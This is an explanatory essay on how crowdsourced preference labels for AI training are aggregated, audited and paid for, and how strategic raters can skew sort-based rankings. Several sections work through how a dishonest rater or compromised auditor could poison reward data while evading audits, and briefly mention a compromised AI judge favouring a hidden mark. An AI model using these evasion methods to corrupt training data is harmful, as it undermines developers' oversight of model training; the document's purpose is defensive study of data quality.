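Crowdsourcing projects, which pay many people small amounts to label data, have long collected several labels for each item. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), they usually collected five or more, and majority voting was still the most common way to combine them.

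Majority voting is an expensive way to deal with careless workers. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, measure the quality of a crowd by

q = the average of (2p − 1)² over all workers

where p is the chance that a worker is right. If 30% of workers are always right and the others guess, q is 0.3. To reach a given accuracy in the worst case, majority voting needs a number of answers per task that grows in proportion to 1/q². Their method needs only on the order of 1/q, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

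The method repeatedly scores each worker by how well their answers match the current best guesses on other tasks, then updates those guesses by giving more weight to the higher-scoring workers. In a test where 28 people compared colours, it began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per task.

This weighting works well against a worker who always lies. That worker has p = 0, so (2p − 1)² equals 1, the same as for a perfect worker. The software can learn to reverse the liar's answers as long as the crowd is right more often than wrong on average.

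A strategic rater is harder to catch because the model assumes that each worker is equally reliable on every task. Someone who lies only about item 100 lies in about 1% of the comparisons in a sort, so the software would rate them as reliable and might give their lies extra weight. Karger and colleagues also point out that a worker with a bad record can start again with a new account.

Weighting raters' votes can even give less accurate results than counting them equally. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports a simulation with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool, a weighted majority was less accurate than a simple one. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until about 35%, though their results varied more from run to run as the number of saboteurs grew.

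Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, come closer to what a sort would need. They estimate how often each rater reverses the true preference, and one version lets this rate depend on the items. In principle, that version could reveal a rater who is honest except when an answer mentions a certain brand, but detection would require many comparisons from that rater, and a single target would provide too few.

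*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the strongest guarantee against collusion. Workers rate items individually, and the aim is to select the best items. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest workers know everything, coordinate perfectly and outnumber the honest ones. Honest workers roughly agree, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If they make up a share α of all workers, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, and the project's manager can find the honest one by rating a few items personally.

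Without the manager's ratings, the task is impossible if honest workers are in the minority. The liars could copy the honest workers' pattern of ratings but attach it to different items, and no one could tell from the data which group was honest.

The number of ratings does not grow with the number of workers or items, as long as there are equally many of each, but it can still be huge. Each worker has to provide on the order of

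1/(β α³ ε⁴)

ratings, where β is the share of items to select and ε the acceptable loss in average quality. With 5% dishonest workers and both β and ε set to 0.1, this is about 117,000 ratings per worker, before any constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this number is probably not the best possible. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items, so a liar could still keep one excellent item out.

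### When the minority is honest

Majority voting also removes honest minority opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, calls majority voting a major source of demographic discrimination, especially in subjective judgments such as whether a text is toxic. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most of the demographic groups it studied consistently judged some kinds of content to be unsafe when the majority had labelled them safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about these objections. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, describes a similar problem in preference training.

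This objection is particularly serious here because a strategic rater and an honest dissenter can give the same answers. If 5% of raters always prefer answers with lists, a vote overrules them whether they are colluding or just like lists.

One option is to keep every rater's answer instead of only the majority's. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority but records the dissenting opinions. Sorting software has to put each item on one side of the pivot, so it would follow the majority, but it could store the split vote and use it in training. However, this preserves dissent only on the pairs that raters judged, and the software infers most pairs in a long list without any votes.

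Developers can also openly ask raters for their personal opinions. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), contains the preferences of 3,603 people in five countries, who followed their own judgment instead of a shared set of criteria. A developer can use such data to train a model to predict each person's choices. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models work better for people whose opinions are popular, and that having more answers from a person made no significant difference. Minority views may therefore remain poorly represented even when the developer keeps them in the data.

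A vote can also hide how strongly people feel. If 70% of raters prefer A by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale and 30% prefer B by three points, B has the higher average score, but A wins 53% of the votes when each rater votes once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that a developer can solve this by asking each person the same question several times, if each answer is an independent draw from that person's preferences. Someone who chooses B every time probably has a stronger preference than someone whose answers vary.

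In one of Aiyer and Shao's methods, a person who gives the same answer five times out of five counts about seven times as much as one who splits three to two. This can give liars more influence, because they can easily give the same answer every time. A developer worried about dishonesty would rather ask five different people once each.

Having several people each sort the whole list avoids part of this conflict. The developer can train on the majority ranking and still keep each person's complete ranking, including the pairs the software inferred.

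## Can audits catch a rater who lies rarely?

An audit can catch a single lie in a sort if it covers the right comparisons and the auditor makes no mistakes. The auditor is a rater the developer trusts more than the original one. Checking every pair of neighbours in the finished list is enough, and for 100 items it adds about 15% to the number of comparisons. Rechecking random answers would probably miss the lie. But honest auditors often disagree with honest raters, so an answer the auditor contradicts is usually not a lie.

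### Why the answers always fit together

A single run of Quicksort never produces contradictory answers because the software skips pairs whose order it has already inferred. As Gui and Shen point out, either answer to each question it asks would fit all the earlier ones.

A consistency check therefore needs extra questions. In the earlier example, the rater falsely preferred item 50 to item 95, and the software inferred the wrong order for 44 other pairs. If the rater is otherwise honest, asking them about any of these pairs would expose a contradiction. But these 44 pairs make up only 1% of the roughly 4,300 that nobody judged, so a developer choosing among them all at random would need about 67 questions for an even chance of finding one. The check would also miss a rater who votes against item 95 every time, because their answers would never contradict each other.

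Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) show in *Spot-Checkers* that a fixed number of questions, however many items there are, is enough to detect pairwise answers that would fit an order only if a substantial share of all pairs were changed. If some pairs count more than others and the tester can learn which only from samples, the number of questions must grow at least with the square root of the number of items, according to *Distribution-Free Testing of Decision Lists with a Sublinear Number of Queries* (2024). Such tests can expose an incoherent rater, but lies that follow a consistent order will pass, and the developer needs answers from someone else to find them.

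### Re-asking answers at random

Suppose the developer re-asks each answer with probability a, and the auditor is always right. The chance of exposing at least one of m lies is

1 − (1 − a)^m

At an audit rate of 5%, the auditor answers about 32 questions in an average sort of 100 items and exposes a single lie 5% of the time. The chance of exposing at least one lie reaches about 50% after 14 lies and 95% after 60.

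Audits would, on average, first catch a rater who lies once per list at the 20th lie. Each of the 19 earlier lies could have moved a list's best answer down 50 places. A developer who finds one lie should therefore recheck the rater's earlier work, which requires a record of who answered what.

Concentrating the audit on the first split helps only if the rater doesn't know about it. Using all 32 questions there would expose a first-round lie 32% of the time, but would miss a rater who waited until the second round to lie. The developer should also wait until the rater has answered before choosing which questions to re-ask, so that nobody can leak the selection in advance.

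### Checking every pair of neighbours

A list is in the right order exactly when every item is better than the one directly below it. If all neighbours are in order, then so are items two or more places apart. An auditor who compares every pair of neighbours and never errs will therefore find at least one reversed pair in any list that isn't sorted.

This check takes n − 1 comparisons for n items. That is 41% of the comparisons in an average sort for eight items, 15% for 100 items and 9% for 1,000 items, so the check adds proportionally more work for short lists.

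A single lie in Quicksort puts the moved item right beside the pivot, so the two neighbours in the wrong order are the two items the rater lied about. In the example, part of the list runs 49, 95, 50, 51 from worse to better, and the auditor says that 95 is better than 50. The software recorded 50 as the pivot, so if there was only one lie, 95 is the item out of place.

A rater has already compared every pair of neighbours in a finished Quicksort list, because a pivot that separated two items would now stand between them. The check therefore repeats 99 of the 648 comparisons, and at least one of the original answers to those 99 is false whenever the order is wrong.

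The number of reversed neighbours in a ranking is a poor measure of how often the rater lied. A rater who pushes item 100 to the bottom with five lies reverses only one pair of neighbours. The ranking from the earlier rater who always prefers answers with lists has about 1,250 pairs in the wrong order, but the only reversed neighbours are the worst answer with a list and the best one without.

### Spot-checks for widespread disorder

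Ergün and colleagues wanted to use far fewer than n comparisons to check that a list is sorted. In the simpler of their two methods, the software picks a random item and searches for it from the middle of the list, as in binary insertion. If the search doesn't end at the item's actual position, the list isn't correctly sorted.

The method works because any two items whose searches succeed must be in the right order. Their searches separate at some middle item, which is better than one of them and worse than the other. If many items are out of place, many searches will fail, so a few random searches should reveal the problem.

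Simpler samples can miss severe disorder. *Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) gives two lists of numbers that should run from low to high, but half the numbers in each would have to change to put it in order. The list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has only one reversed pair of neighbours, so a random sample of neighbours will probably miss it. The rater who prefers lists produces this pattern. In the list 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, every item has swapped places with a neighbour, but only five of the 45 pairs are reversed, so a random sample of pairs will often miss the disorder.

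Raskhodnikova also describes a test that compares items at carefully chosen distances. If at least a share ε of the items would have to change, it finds a reversed pair at least two-thirds of the time with

(4 log₂ n)/ε

comparisons. For 10,000 items with 10% out of place, that is about 530 comparisons, compared with 9,999 for all neighbours. For 100 items it is about 266, more than checking every pair of neighbours. Ergün and colleagues prove that the number has to grow at least with log n. According to *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018), this limit holds even for tests that can read the items' values instead of just comparing them.

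The guarantee is of no use against one moved item. With 100 items, ε would be 1%, and the formula gives about 2,660 comparisons, more than half of all possible pairs. The next table compares the audits for a list of 100, assuming an auditor who never errs:

| Audit | Comparisons | Chance of noticing one lie that drops the best answer | Chance of noticing a rater who always prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
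| Random answers | 32 | 5% | 99% |
| Random answers | 99 | 15% | almost 100% |
| Random pairs of neighbours | 32 | 32% | 32% |
| All pairs of neighbours | 99 | 100% | 100% |
| Binary searches for 6 items | about 30 | 16% | 98% |
| Binary searches for 20 items | about 100 | 38% | almost 100% |

A developer who can check only a few comparisons has to choose which kind of lie to look for, because sampling neighbouring items in the ranking is the best way to find a single moved answer but the worst way to find a general bias. With 99 comparisons for 100 items, the developer can check every neighbouring pair, which is the best choice in both cases.

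### When honest raters disagree

Real auditors make mistakes, and many comparisons may have no right answer. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) had up to ten people compare the outputs of language models, with ties allowed. The raters agreed about 70% of the time on average. If an auditor is just another honest rater, about 30% of honest answers will fail a re-check.

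*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports similar disagreement about whether answers in a public preference dataset were harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. When the researchers labelled 400 items a second time, the agreement score was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given how common each label was, that also corresponds to about 70% agreement. The totals for each label hardly changed, so raters can have similar totals even when they disagree about many individual items.

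A developer could look for raters whose answers fail audits more often than usual. If honest raters fail 30% of the time and dishonest raters fail 35%, a test that catches 80% of dishonest raters and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones needs about 530 audited answers per rater. In a project with 10,000 honest raters, this test would wrongly flag about 500. Reducing false alarms to one in a thousand honest raters raises the number of audited answers to about 1,300 per rater.

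If honest answers fail the audit 30% of the time and reversed ones 70%, a rater would have to reverse one answer in eight to raise the failure rate to even 35%. The rater who sends the best of 100 items to the bottom tells only 8.4 lies in 648 answers on average. Even if the auditor contradicted every lie, the failure rate would rise only from 30% to about 30.9%. Detecting that increase would take about 16,000 audited answers, or every answer from about 25 such sorts.

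### The most damaging lies are the hardest to explain away

Counting disagreements treats them all alike, although some are much more suspicious than others. Honest raters rarely confuse distant items in the Bradley-Terry model that Maystre and Grossglauser use. Suppose that in a list of 100, each item scores 0.1 points above the one below it:

| Places one lie moves an item | Chance that an honest rater would give the same answer | Chance that three honest auditors would all contradict it |
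|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 19% |
| 10 | 27% | 39% |
| 20 | 12% | 68% |
| 30 | 5% | 86% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 98% |

A lie that moves an item three places is practically impossible to prove but does little harm, while one that moves it 50 places is very hard to pass off as a mistake. A rough way to weigh damage against deniability is to multiply the distance by the chance that an honest rater would give the same answer. This product is highest at about 13 places. A rater can't get around this by repeating small lies within one list, because Quicksort limits how far they can add up.

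The developer can't simply look for false answers about distant items, because the lie makes those items look close. Items 50 and 95 are neighbours in the finished list, so the false answer looks like a judgement between two similar items. Only new answers, or scores from another source, can show how far apart they really are.

Honest disagreement also makes a single neighbour check hard to interpret. With a gap of 0.1 points, an honest auditor would contradict about 47 of the 98 other pairs of neighbours, even if all were in the right order. The contradiction about items 50 and 95 would not stand out from these.

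Asking more auditors solves most of this problem. The developer can ask one auditor about each pair of neighbours, then pass the pairs that auditor contradicts to a second, and so on for up to five auditors. This takes about 187 answers on average, or 29% as many as the original sort. There is a 95% chance that all five auditors contradict the false pair, and they would all contradict only two or three other pairs. A real list would also contain some reversals from honest mistakes, which the developer would want to correct anyway.

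A dishonest rater could try to disguise a large move as several small ones, for example by making part of the list run 49, 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 51. Item 100 is still far too low, but reversed neighbours are at most ten places apart, so each reversal looks like a plausible mistake. If the first pivot is item 50, this takes about 12 lies instead of one. A random 5% sample of answers to re-ask would then include at least one lie nearly half the time, and the lie that put item 100 below item 50 would still be hard to explain as a mistake.

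Small lies that could each pass as an honest close call are easier to detect when the rater favours the same feature, such as a brand, across many lists. If honest raters choose the brand in half of such close comparisons, an honest rater has about a one in a thousand chance of choosing it ten times out of ten. But the developer has to think of checking for that brand, and checking hundreds of features would turn up some striking patterns by chance.

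### Questions with known answers

A developer can mix in comparisons whose answers are already known instead of paying an auditor for each check. These questions catch careless raters, but a strategic rater can answer them honestly, since someone who only wants to lower item 100's rank has no reason to lie about anything else.

Raters may also recognise the checks. A check needs an answer that every honest rater would agree on, so one option is often absurdly bad, while many of Quicksort's real questions compare options of similar quality. Every real question in a round also includes the pivot, so a question without it stands out. Because Quicksort never asks about the same pair twice, a rater who knows the algorithm can recognise any repeated question as a test.

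A developer can hide a check among the answers being sorted by having the software add one of known quality, such as a good answer with a serious factual error inserted. Raters will compare it with the pivots like any other item. In a sort of 100 answers, this adds about eight comparisons. The developer has to guess the rater's motive, however, because the planted answer should have the feature the rater favours. To catch a rater who favours answers with lists, for example, it should be clearly bad but contain a list.

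Repeated questions are another common check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items. They advise leaving at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably saving it for a different session, because repeats placed too close together can spoil the test. They estimate that judging a rater's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

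Honest people often fail consistency tests. Ghafouri and colleagues examined *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which paid volunteers rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave a rating of 100 to one request for help with disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Comparisons may be more stable than ratings, but a dishonest rater who always votes against item 100 would still pass, because those votes would be perfectly consistent.

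### Statistical models of reliability

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to judge raters without known answers or repeated questions. Their raters are chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers. The company can't easily test these users because they write their own prompts. Cai and Li therefore take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users choose it about half the time.

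If μ is the share of comparisons in which an attentive user would choose the stronger model, a user's chance of choosing it is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always pays attention. The software starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, estimates η for each user from their choices, updates the guess and repeats. It then trains only on answers from users with a high η. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting models.

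The choices alone can't separate μ from η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. The method also needs about 150 choices from each user to tell an attentive user from one who guesses, if μ = 0.6 and the developer accepts the same error rates as in the audit above.

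The statistical model does not account for deliberate lying. A rater who reverses every answer would have an η of −1, but the lowest allowed value is 0, so the software would mistake them for a careless rater and remove them. A rater who reverses 1.3% of their answers, like the one who sends item 100 to the bottom, would have an η of about 0.97 and pass as highly attentive. Someone who always votes for the stronger model out of loyalty to its maker would get the best possible score.

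### The cost of excluding raters

Removing suspicious raters can change the results even if none of them is dishonest. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater in PluriHarms an inconsistency score by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that rater's ratings. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing inconsistent raters therefore makes the majority stricter, and they report that such filtering reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

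The 18.6% figure is less clear-cut because it may combine two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the outcome for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Those 28 changes would match the 18.6% if there were about 150 prompts, in which case removing the inconsistent half changed the outcome for only about 11% of prompts.

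Filtering raters by their inconsistency scores could also remove some of the most discerning ones. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who distinguishes between them may score as less consistent than one who rates them all as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate group of bad raters, and demographic or psychological traits explained almost none of the differences. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

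Filtering raters by how often they disagree with an auditor also removes people whose honest views differ from the auditor's. A developer can limit the damage by using audits to decide which comparisons need more votes, and by excluding a rater only after several contradictions that honest disagreement can't explain. Excluding a rater doesn't repair the lists they have already sorted.

### If the auditor is compromised

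No study appears to have tested an audit of a sort with a compromised auditor, so the figures below are calculated from the formulas. If a share c of auditors covers up for the liar and the software assigns checks at random, the chance of exposing each lie falls from a to a(1 − c). With 20% of auditors compromised, re-asking 5% of answers exposes a lie 4% of the time. Checking every pair of neighbours exposes it 80% of the time, or 96% if two auditors judge each pair and one contradiction is enough. If a single compromised auditor does all the checks, the chance is zero.

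A compromised auditor can also corrupt the results of honest raters. If the auditor's answer automatically replaces the rater's, and the software then reinserts the item by binary search, one false answer can drop the best of 100 items by about 50 places. The auditor could also get honest raters excluded by contradicting them. It is safer to send disputed comparisons to a third person, and to hide from auditors which questions are checks and what the rater answered.

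An AI auditor built on the same model as the AI judge would usually repeat the judge's mistakes. Choosing an auditor because it agrees with the existing raters doesn't solve this, since the auditor may share their biases. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related objection that when developers validate an AI judge against human answers, high agreement means little if those answers didn't reflect real preferences. The developer therefore needs some comparisons that people outside the rating pool have judged carefully, and has to keep those comparisons from both raters and auditors.

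## Can aggregation rules or payments remove the reason to lie?

Some aggregation rules leave raters no reason to lie, but in the worst case they give much poorer results than an ordinary rule would with honest raters. Payments can make honesty the most profitable choice, but that only removes the reason to lie for raters who care more about the money than the outcome. Most of the research assumes that the developer chooses all the questions in advance, which isn't true of sorting-based collection.

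### Training can reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C. An answer gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer, so A wins by five points to four if everyone is honest. The third rater can force a tie by claiming that C is better than A. If there is also a fourth answer, D, that everyone likes least, claiming that both C and D are better than A makes B the winner:

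| Answers compared | Third rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | honest | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Three | puts A last | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Four | honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Four | puts A last | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, and points out that this can give raters a reason to lie. Voters in Kiribati have exploited the Borda count in elections.

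*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores settle when predicted and actual wins match, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a separate score for each answer, whereas a real reward model has to infer scores from the text.

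In the last row of the table, B wins even though two of the three raters prefer A to every other answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would prevent B's win here, because A still wins each comparison two votes to one. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers take such votes, which amounts to ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. The lie could then work only if another rater also preferred C or D to A.

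Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training gives raters no reason to lie if each rater always chooses the option they like better. The result differs from the table's because the paper's raters care about every choice the trained model will make between pairs like those in the training data, while the table's third rater cares only about which answer comes first. A rater in the paper who falsely reports preferring C to A therefore makes the model worse for themselves on that pair. Real training is somewhere in between, since it favours high-scoring answers but limits how far the model can drift.

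Even in the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a rater can gain by exaggerating once honest answers vary. Suppose five raters judge many pairs in which one answer contains a list. Four of them choose the list 40% of the time and the fifth chooses it 60% of the time, so the trained model chooses it 44% of the time. If the fifth rater exaggerates by always choosing the list, that figure rises to 52%.

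### What no voting rule can do

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome they prefer by answering falsely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three outcomes can win and raters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater always gets their favourite. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can also pick the dictator at random or restrict the choice to two outcomes fixed in advance.

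The theorem does not show that raters can often benefit from lying, or that they would know enough about the others' answers to find a lie that helps them. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two outcomes, where majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the option a rater likes less can only help that option win. A rater therefore has no reason to lie in a single comparison taken on its own, but gains one when software combines several comparisons into a ranking.

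In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) work out what the theorem means for preference training. Each of their k raters judges a fixed set of pairs and values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest total value.

In one of their examples, one rater cares only about the first feature, say accuracy, and another only about the second, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on warmth. A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The liar's actual value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

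A single liar can also destroy almost all attainable value. In the example that proves this, each honest rater has a weak preference, while the liar claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. That claim outweighs all the honest preferences combined. The proof covers only one training method, which adds up the raters' estimated preferences, so other methods may be less fragile.

Strategyproof rules remove the reason to lie but can miss good compromises. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 to each of them, for a total of 4.95. Choosing a rater at random and using their favourite is strategyproof, but it yields a total of about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total, which is 20%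 with five raters and 1% with a hundred.

Real preferences may be easier to aggregate. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a random dictatorship on four datasets, including the preferences of 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset, and found that it lost only a limited share of the best possible total value.

### Using the median

Other strategyproof rules are possible if raters' preferences are limited in some way. For example, several people might rate an answer on a scale, each wanting the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a rater who thinks the right rating is 3 and exaggerates to pull the average down from 5 to 4, while the median stays at 6. Honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6 would fit these figures, with the first rater reporting 0 instead of 3. The median would then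 be 6 whatever that rater reported, because the other two ratings are both 6. If the others had given 6 and 8, the first rater could change the median only by reporting more than 6, which would move it further from 3.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to the features of an answer. Their method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature, then takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians.

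The proof assumes the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Training then maximises every feature with a positive median and minimises every feature with a negative one. A rater who likes lists can therefore only lose by pretending to dislike them. This reasoning would fail if adding lists always made answers longer.

Even under these conditions, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can turn a slightly positive median negative. Quadrupling the number of pairs each rater judges halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying, provided the pairs cover the full range of features. More raters bring the median closer to the average preference, but the guarantee then requires more comparisons from each rater. With twice as many raters, keeping the estimation error within the same limit takes four times as many comparisons per rater,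 or eight times as many in total.

The median also doesn't change what raters want. Someone who wants the model to recommend a sponsor's product can say so honestly. The rule only stops them from gaining extra influence by exaggerating.

### Paying for answers that fit

A developer who wants to pay for correct answers has to know which ones are correct. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a company that offers raters a contract and raters who then decide how carefully to work. It identifies two obstacles. Honest raters can disagree, so there is often no correct answer, and the quality of the trained model reveals little about any one rater's work.

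When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it usually rejected applicants who agreed with its researchers' answers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). A bonus for matching known answers would also encourage care, but a rater who lies only about a single target could still collect nearly all of it.

Peer prediction avoids the need for known answers by comparing raters with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 2004 and 2005. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapted it to pairwise comparisons. When a rater compares A with B, the software picks a third item, C, and uses one other rater's comparison of C with A and another's comparison of C with B. The payment is

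s × (s_B − s_A)

where s is 1 if the rater prefers A to B and −1 otherwise, s_B is 1 if C beats B and −1 otherwise, and s_A is the same for C against A. If the rater prefers A to B and the other two answers put C between them, with A on top, the payment is 2. If they put C between A and B with B on top, it is −2. If C beats both or loses to both, it is zero.

This payment works well against the lie about items 50 and 95. Of the 98 other items, 44 rank between these two. If the software picks the third item at random and the other raters answer correctly, a rater earns 0.9 on average for preferring item 95 and loses 0.9 for preferring item 50. No item ranks between items 50 and 51, so either answer about that pair earns nothing. The penalty is therefore largest for the lies that would do the most damage in a sort.

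Chen and colleagues prove that a rater earns the most on average by telling the truth if the other raters do too, which makes honesty an equilibrium. They assume that raters care only about their pay and that their judgments differ only by chance. If opinions are polarised, an otherwise honest rater with a minority view may earn more by hiding it.

The researchers tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, choosing people of similar background to limit disagreement. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount for their actual rankings, compared with about half if everyone had ranked at random.

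Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If all raters reverse every answer, they earn the same as if they were all honest. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such scheme can avoid this without extra knowledge. Raters can also collude on a single target. If they all treat item 100 as the worst, a rater who ranks item 50 above item 100 earns 1 on average, and one who honestly ranks item 100 higher loses 1. A small group has much less to gain, because the software can choose the other two raters at random.

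How a developer turns scores into payments also matters. If raters get a bonus only above a certain score, someone just below it may prefer a risky strategy to the one with the highest average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that no existing scheme naturally keeps honesty the best choice under such rules without strong assumptions. It proposes one that does so for questions with two possible answers.

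Payments for honesty also have to outweigh what outsiders pay raters to lie. If an audit exposes 5% of lies, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the outside payment for lying to lose the rater money on average. A developer can withhold wages and future work, but a competitor may be able to offer more than both are worth.

A compromised AI judge doesn't respond to pay. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead uses peer prediction scores to train AI models, and proves that answering honestly scores best if the pool of models is large and diverse. Such training could correct a judge that favours a hidden mark only if some of the training examples contained the mark.

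### When an answer decides the next question

In a sort, a rater can also lie to influence which questions come next. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments. In one example, a participant thinks event 1 has a 30% chance and event 2 a 70% chance. They have $1 to spend on claims that pay $1 if a given event happens. In the first round, each claim costs $1. The experimenter then raises the price of the chosen claim to $1.33 and lowers the price of the other to $0.67, to find out how strong the preference is. One of the two rounds, picked at random, determines the participant's payout.

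An honest participant buys claims on event 2 in both rounds and earns about $0.61 on average. A participant who falsely chooses event 1 in the first round can buy claims on event 2 at half the price in the second round, and earns about $0.68.

A lie can steer a sort in a similar way. Suppose the software sorts the four answers from the table and assigns each comparison at random to one of the three raters. If everyone is honest, no pivot separates A and B, so a rater always compares them directly. B finishes first in the 33% of sorts where the third rater gets that comparison.

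The third rater can do better by voting against A whenever the pivot is C or D. If A lands below that pivot, B stays above it, and nobody compares A with B. This raises B's chance of finishing first to 46%. With 100 answers, A is compared with many more pivots, and B's chance rises to about 81%.

Asking all three raters about every comparison would defeat this lie, because A would win each vote by at least two to one. Giving each whole list to one randomly chosen rater, which is a random dictatorship, would also remove the reason for it, because no other rater would affect the order. B would finish first in 33% of sorts, but a malicious rater would control every list they received. Exaggeration could also help a rater again when the developer trains one reward model on lists from many raters.

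Within a single list, training on the finished ranking adds no new reason to exaggerate, because each answer beats exactly the answers ranked below it. Training only on the judged pairs is less predictable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the match with the Borda count depends on drawing the two answers in each pair independently, which a sort doesn't do. When the draws are correlated, the trained model can be arbitrarily worse for its users than the best possible one, even if every rater is honest.

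The median method has a related problem. Its guarantee depends on how well each rater's pairs cover the possible features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that raters can't influence this when the pairs are fixed. But in a sort, raters' answers help determine the later pairs.

Peer prediction would need extra questions, because the penalty, a payment of −2, requires three answers that form a cycle, and a single run of Quicksort never produces one. The answers collected during the sort can therefore earn a rater a bonus but never a penalty. To penalise the lie about items 50 and 95, the developer would have to ask other raters to compare both items with one that ranks between them, and the sort skips at least one of those comparisons.

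Echenique and Prasad show that adaptive questions can be compatible with honesty. In one experiment, the researcher uses a binary search to quickly find the sum of money that a participant values as much as a lottery ticket. The participant has no reason to lie if the payment depends only on their final decision. This works because the experimenter controls everything the participant stands to gain. A developer controls a rater's pay, but a strategic rater also cares about how the model turns out.
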